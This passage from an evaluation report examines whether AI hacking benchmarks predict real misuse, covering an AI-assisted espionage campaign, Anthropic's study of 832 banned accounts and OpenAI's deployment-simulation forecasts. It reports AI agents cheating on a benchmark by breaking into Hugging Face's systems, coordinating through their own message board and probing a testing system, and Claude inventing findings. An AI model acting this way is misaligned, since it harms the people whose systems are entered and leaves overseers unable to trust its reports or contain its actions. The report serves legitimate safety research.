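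However, the campaign may look more impressive than it was. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. A state-sponsored group could also have paid human hackers to do the same job, and nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations those hackers would have broken into. The record therefore shows that AI was used and probably made the work faster, but not that the attacks would have failed without it. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, lists the campaign with much the same details, but its entry doesn't settle this either.

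Anthropic's evaluations were better at showing the general trend. When it announced the campaign, Anthropic said its tests had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected attackers to benefit, but was struck by how soon they did at scale.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

One espionage campaign can't show how misuse in general is changing. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarises a larger study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher on Anthropic's scale rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second.

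*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, the longer version by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), explains that each account gets a score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of ratings for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Guru and colleagues add the ratings instead of multiplying them so that working malware still gets a high score even if nobody has found a victim. They acknowledge that, as a result, the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

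Guru and colleagues also matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. About two thirds of the 832 users had Claude help write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network), but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users. They present lateral movement as the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but this finding is partly circular because their scoring gives late-stage techniques like this one a high weight. The number of techniques a person used was a poor guide to their risk score. The espionage group scored the maximum of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users.

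The rise from 33% to 56% is too large to be due to chance. If each half of the year contributed about 416 accounts, the 95% interval for the increase would be roughly 16 to 29 percentage points. But that interval reflects only sampling error, and selection bias is a much bigger problem. To enter the sample, an account had to be detected, banned and documented in enough detail for analysis, and all three may have become more likely for serious offenders.

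Suppose that one third of malicious accounts were medium risk or higher throughout the year, and that in the first half all accounts were equally likely to enter the sample. If Anthropic then became 2.5 times as likely to include a higher-risk account as a lower-risk one, the higher-risk share of the sample would rise from 33% to 56% (odds of 2.5 to 2). The whole increase would appear in the sample even though the attackers hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed, but point out that users also asked for different kinds of help. For example, searching for accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. This makes a real change in behaviour more plausible, although better detection of intruders could produce the same shift.

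Even a real change wouldn't validate a capability threshold. The study doesn't report which model each account used, so nobody can compare accounts on higher-scoring and lower-scoring models. It includes only offenders, so it can't show what share of each model's users misused it. It measures how worrying Anthropic judged each case to be, not the damage it caused. The sample also can't support the study's claim that the number of offenders is growing, because it is a selected subset and the published figures don't give a count for each half of the year.

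Anthropic could fix much of this with data it already has. It would need to publish, for each model, the number of accounts, the number banned for hacking and the date each new detection method started.

### Do high scores carry over to real targets?

Early in 2025, it was reasonable to doubt that hacking tests had much to do with real attacks. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that researchers had put a lot of work into capabilities that never became practical threats. It recommends studying how attackers operate and how much damage they could do, as well as what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that automated tests in a controlled environment often overestimate how useful AI systems are in changing, real-world conditions.

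Events have weakened the first part of the 2025 argument. Within a year of its publication, spies had used Claude to break into real organisations, and by mid-2026 a threat report documented criminals doing so routinely. The evidence fits the second part better. The espionage group succeeded because of its framework, its cover story and its human supervisors, none of which are measured by a model's Cybench score. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that fixed benchmarks miss harm that develops over a long exchange. Attackers rely on harm developing this way when they divide an operation into innocent-looking requests.

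The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered real systems unasked show whether abilities measured in tests work against real defences, although the incidents weren't misuse. In the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model were trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. According to Epoch AI, they exploited at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems.

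In its retrospective, published the day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI argues that the details would have been hard to predict, but that tests had already shown that leading models could carry out this kind of attack with their safeguards off. It cites several independent benchmarks, including the UK institute's simulated networks and a test by Irregular in which GPT-5.6 Sol found new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. On Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the earlier trend. The UK institute had also reported that a model accidentally given an impossible task tried to get into the testing system instead.

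This is good evidence that high scores on realistic hacking tests reflect an ability that works outside the laboratory. But the explanation came after the event. Nobody had written down beforehand which score would imply a break-in at a real company, and an analysis that starts from a known break-in can't count false alarms. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also attributes the incident primarily to the unreleased prototype, while most of the scores are for a different model. The same report confirms that the models lacked the cyber safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the incident is evidence of their ability but not of the risk as deployed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and also concluded that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days using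 their own message board.

Other incidents provide less evidence about the value of high scores. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. In Anthropic's three cases, the models got in through weak passwords, unprotected pages and other common errors, according to an unsigned blog post, onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*. If that is right, a model well below a strict threshold might have done the same. These cases show that a model can cause real-world harm, but not that a threshold is in the right place.

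Epoch AI's analysis suggests that misuse of the strongest models has been limited because OpenAI and Anthropic control who can use their full hacking abilities. So far, these models have probably mainly helped defenders find and fix flaws. If similar abilities became widely available, Epoch AI would expect many more attacks at least as sophisticated as the one on Hugging Face. The UK institute and Irregular estimate that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in hacking ability in July 2026. To test Epoch AI's prediction, researchers could write down now what they expect to happen when an open model reaches the level of Mythos 5, and how they will count attacks by people whose downloads nobody monitors.

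### A forecast that OpenAI checked after release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their study of model behaviour, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is the best example of checking a prediction against real use.

1. They took a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
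2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies of each kind was the forecast.
4. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model, which gave the actual rate.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard test, which uses "challenging prompts" that had made earlier models misbehave, and with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

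For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 of the same 13 (54%). Three of the prompts' six errors were extremism cases in which neither the old nor the new model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but this is very little data.

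Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is fairly easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Among the 27 comparisons for which Williams and colleagues list both sets of rates, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.89 with the actual rates, while using the previous model's rates as the forecast gives about 0.83.

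For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that simple forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. It did best where rates had changed a lot, beating the forecast in 8 of 11 such cases. Its worst error was a 21-fold underestimate. It predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the simulated and real software around the model. Without such mismatches, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

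Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts in advance and reported every later change, so readers can see how much the changes mattered. The table gives one-sided p-values for the claim that the simulation was more accurate.

| Version of the analysis | Against the previous rate | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved simulation, made after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
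| Corrected for errors found after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections made the simulation look worse, so there is no sign that the team was adjusting the analysis to get a good result. But only the first row is a forecast made before the release, and in that row the simulation did not convincingly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the last result against the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation.

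The study measured models' behavior rather than the harm people did with them, but two of its categories come close to misuse. Disallowed replies about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 31 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 11 with GPT-5.4, and those about violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 16. Newer models, which are usually more capable, produced less of this material in ordinary use. The rates don't show how useful each reply was to an offender, and a single very good answer could matter more than a hundred vague ones.

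The simulation is also much harder for a model to recognise as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that for real conversations.

A developer could adapt this design to misuse by taking conversations from accounts it had banned for hacking, cutting them off at the same kind of point, and having both the old and the new model continue them with safeguards off. Experts would then rate how much each answer would help an attacker, without knowing which model wrote it. The developer could publish the predicted increase before release and afterwards rate newly detected cases the same way. A second run with safeguards on would give a separate forecast of the risk as deployed. Both forecasts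 should have to beat a baseline that assumes no change, as in OpenAI's study.

The method would work less well for the cases that matter most. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The simulation also can't show what offenders will attempt once a better model is available, because it replaces only one reply in an old conversation and the user never reacts to it.

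Most hacking doesn't happen in a chat window. Of the 832 banned users in Anthropic's study, 80% had misused Claude Code, where one operation can involve hundreds of commands that depend on the state of other computers. Williams and colleagues partly addressed this difficulty by having another AI model imitate the results of such commands. In records of OpenAI employees' programming work, an AI judge could no longer tell imitated results from real ones, choosing wrongly 49.5% of the time. Imitating a stranger's network during a break-in would be much harder, because the developer has no copy of it.

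Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they can't see private conversations. The simulation's average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75-fold with recent private data. OpenAI reports that WildChat works worst for technical tasks and for agents that act on their own, where most of the recorded hacking takes place.
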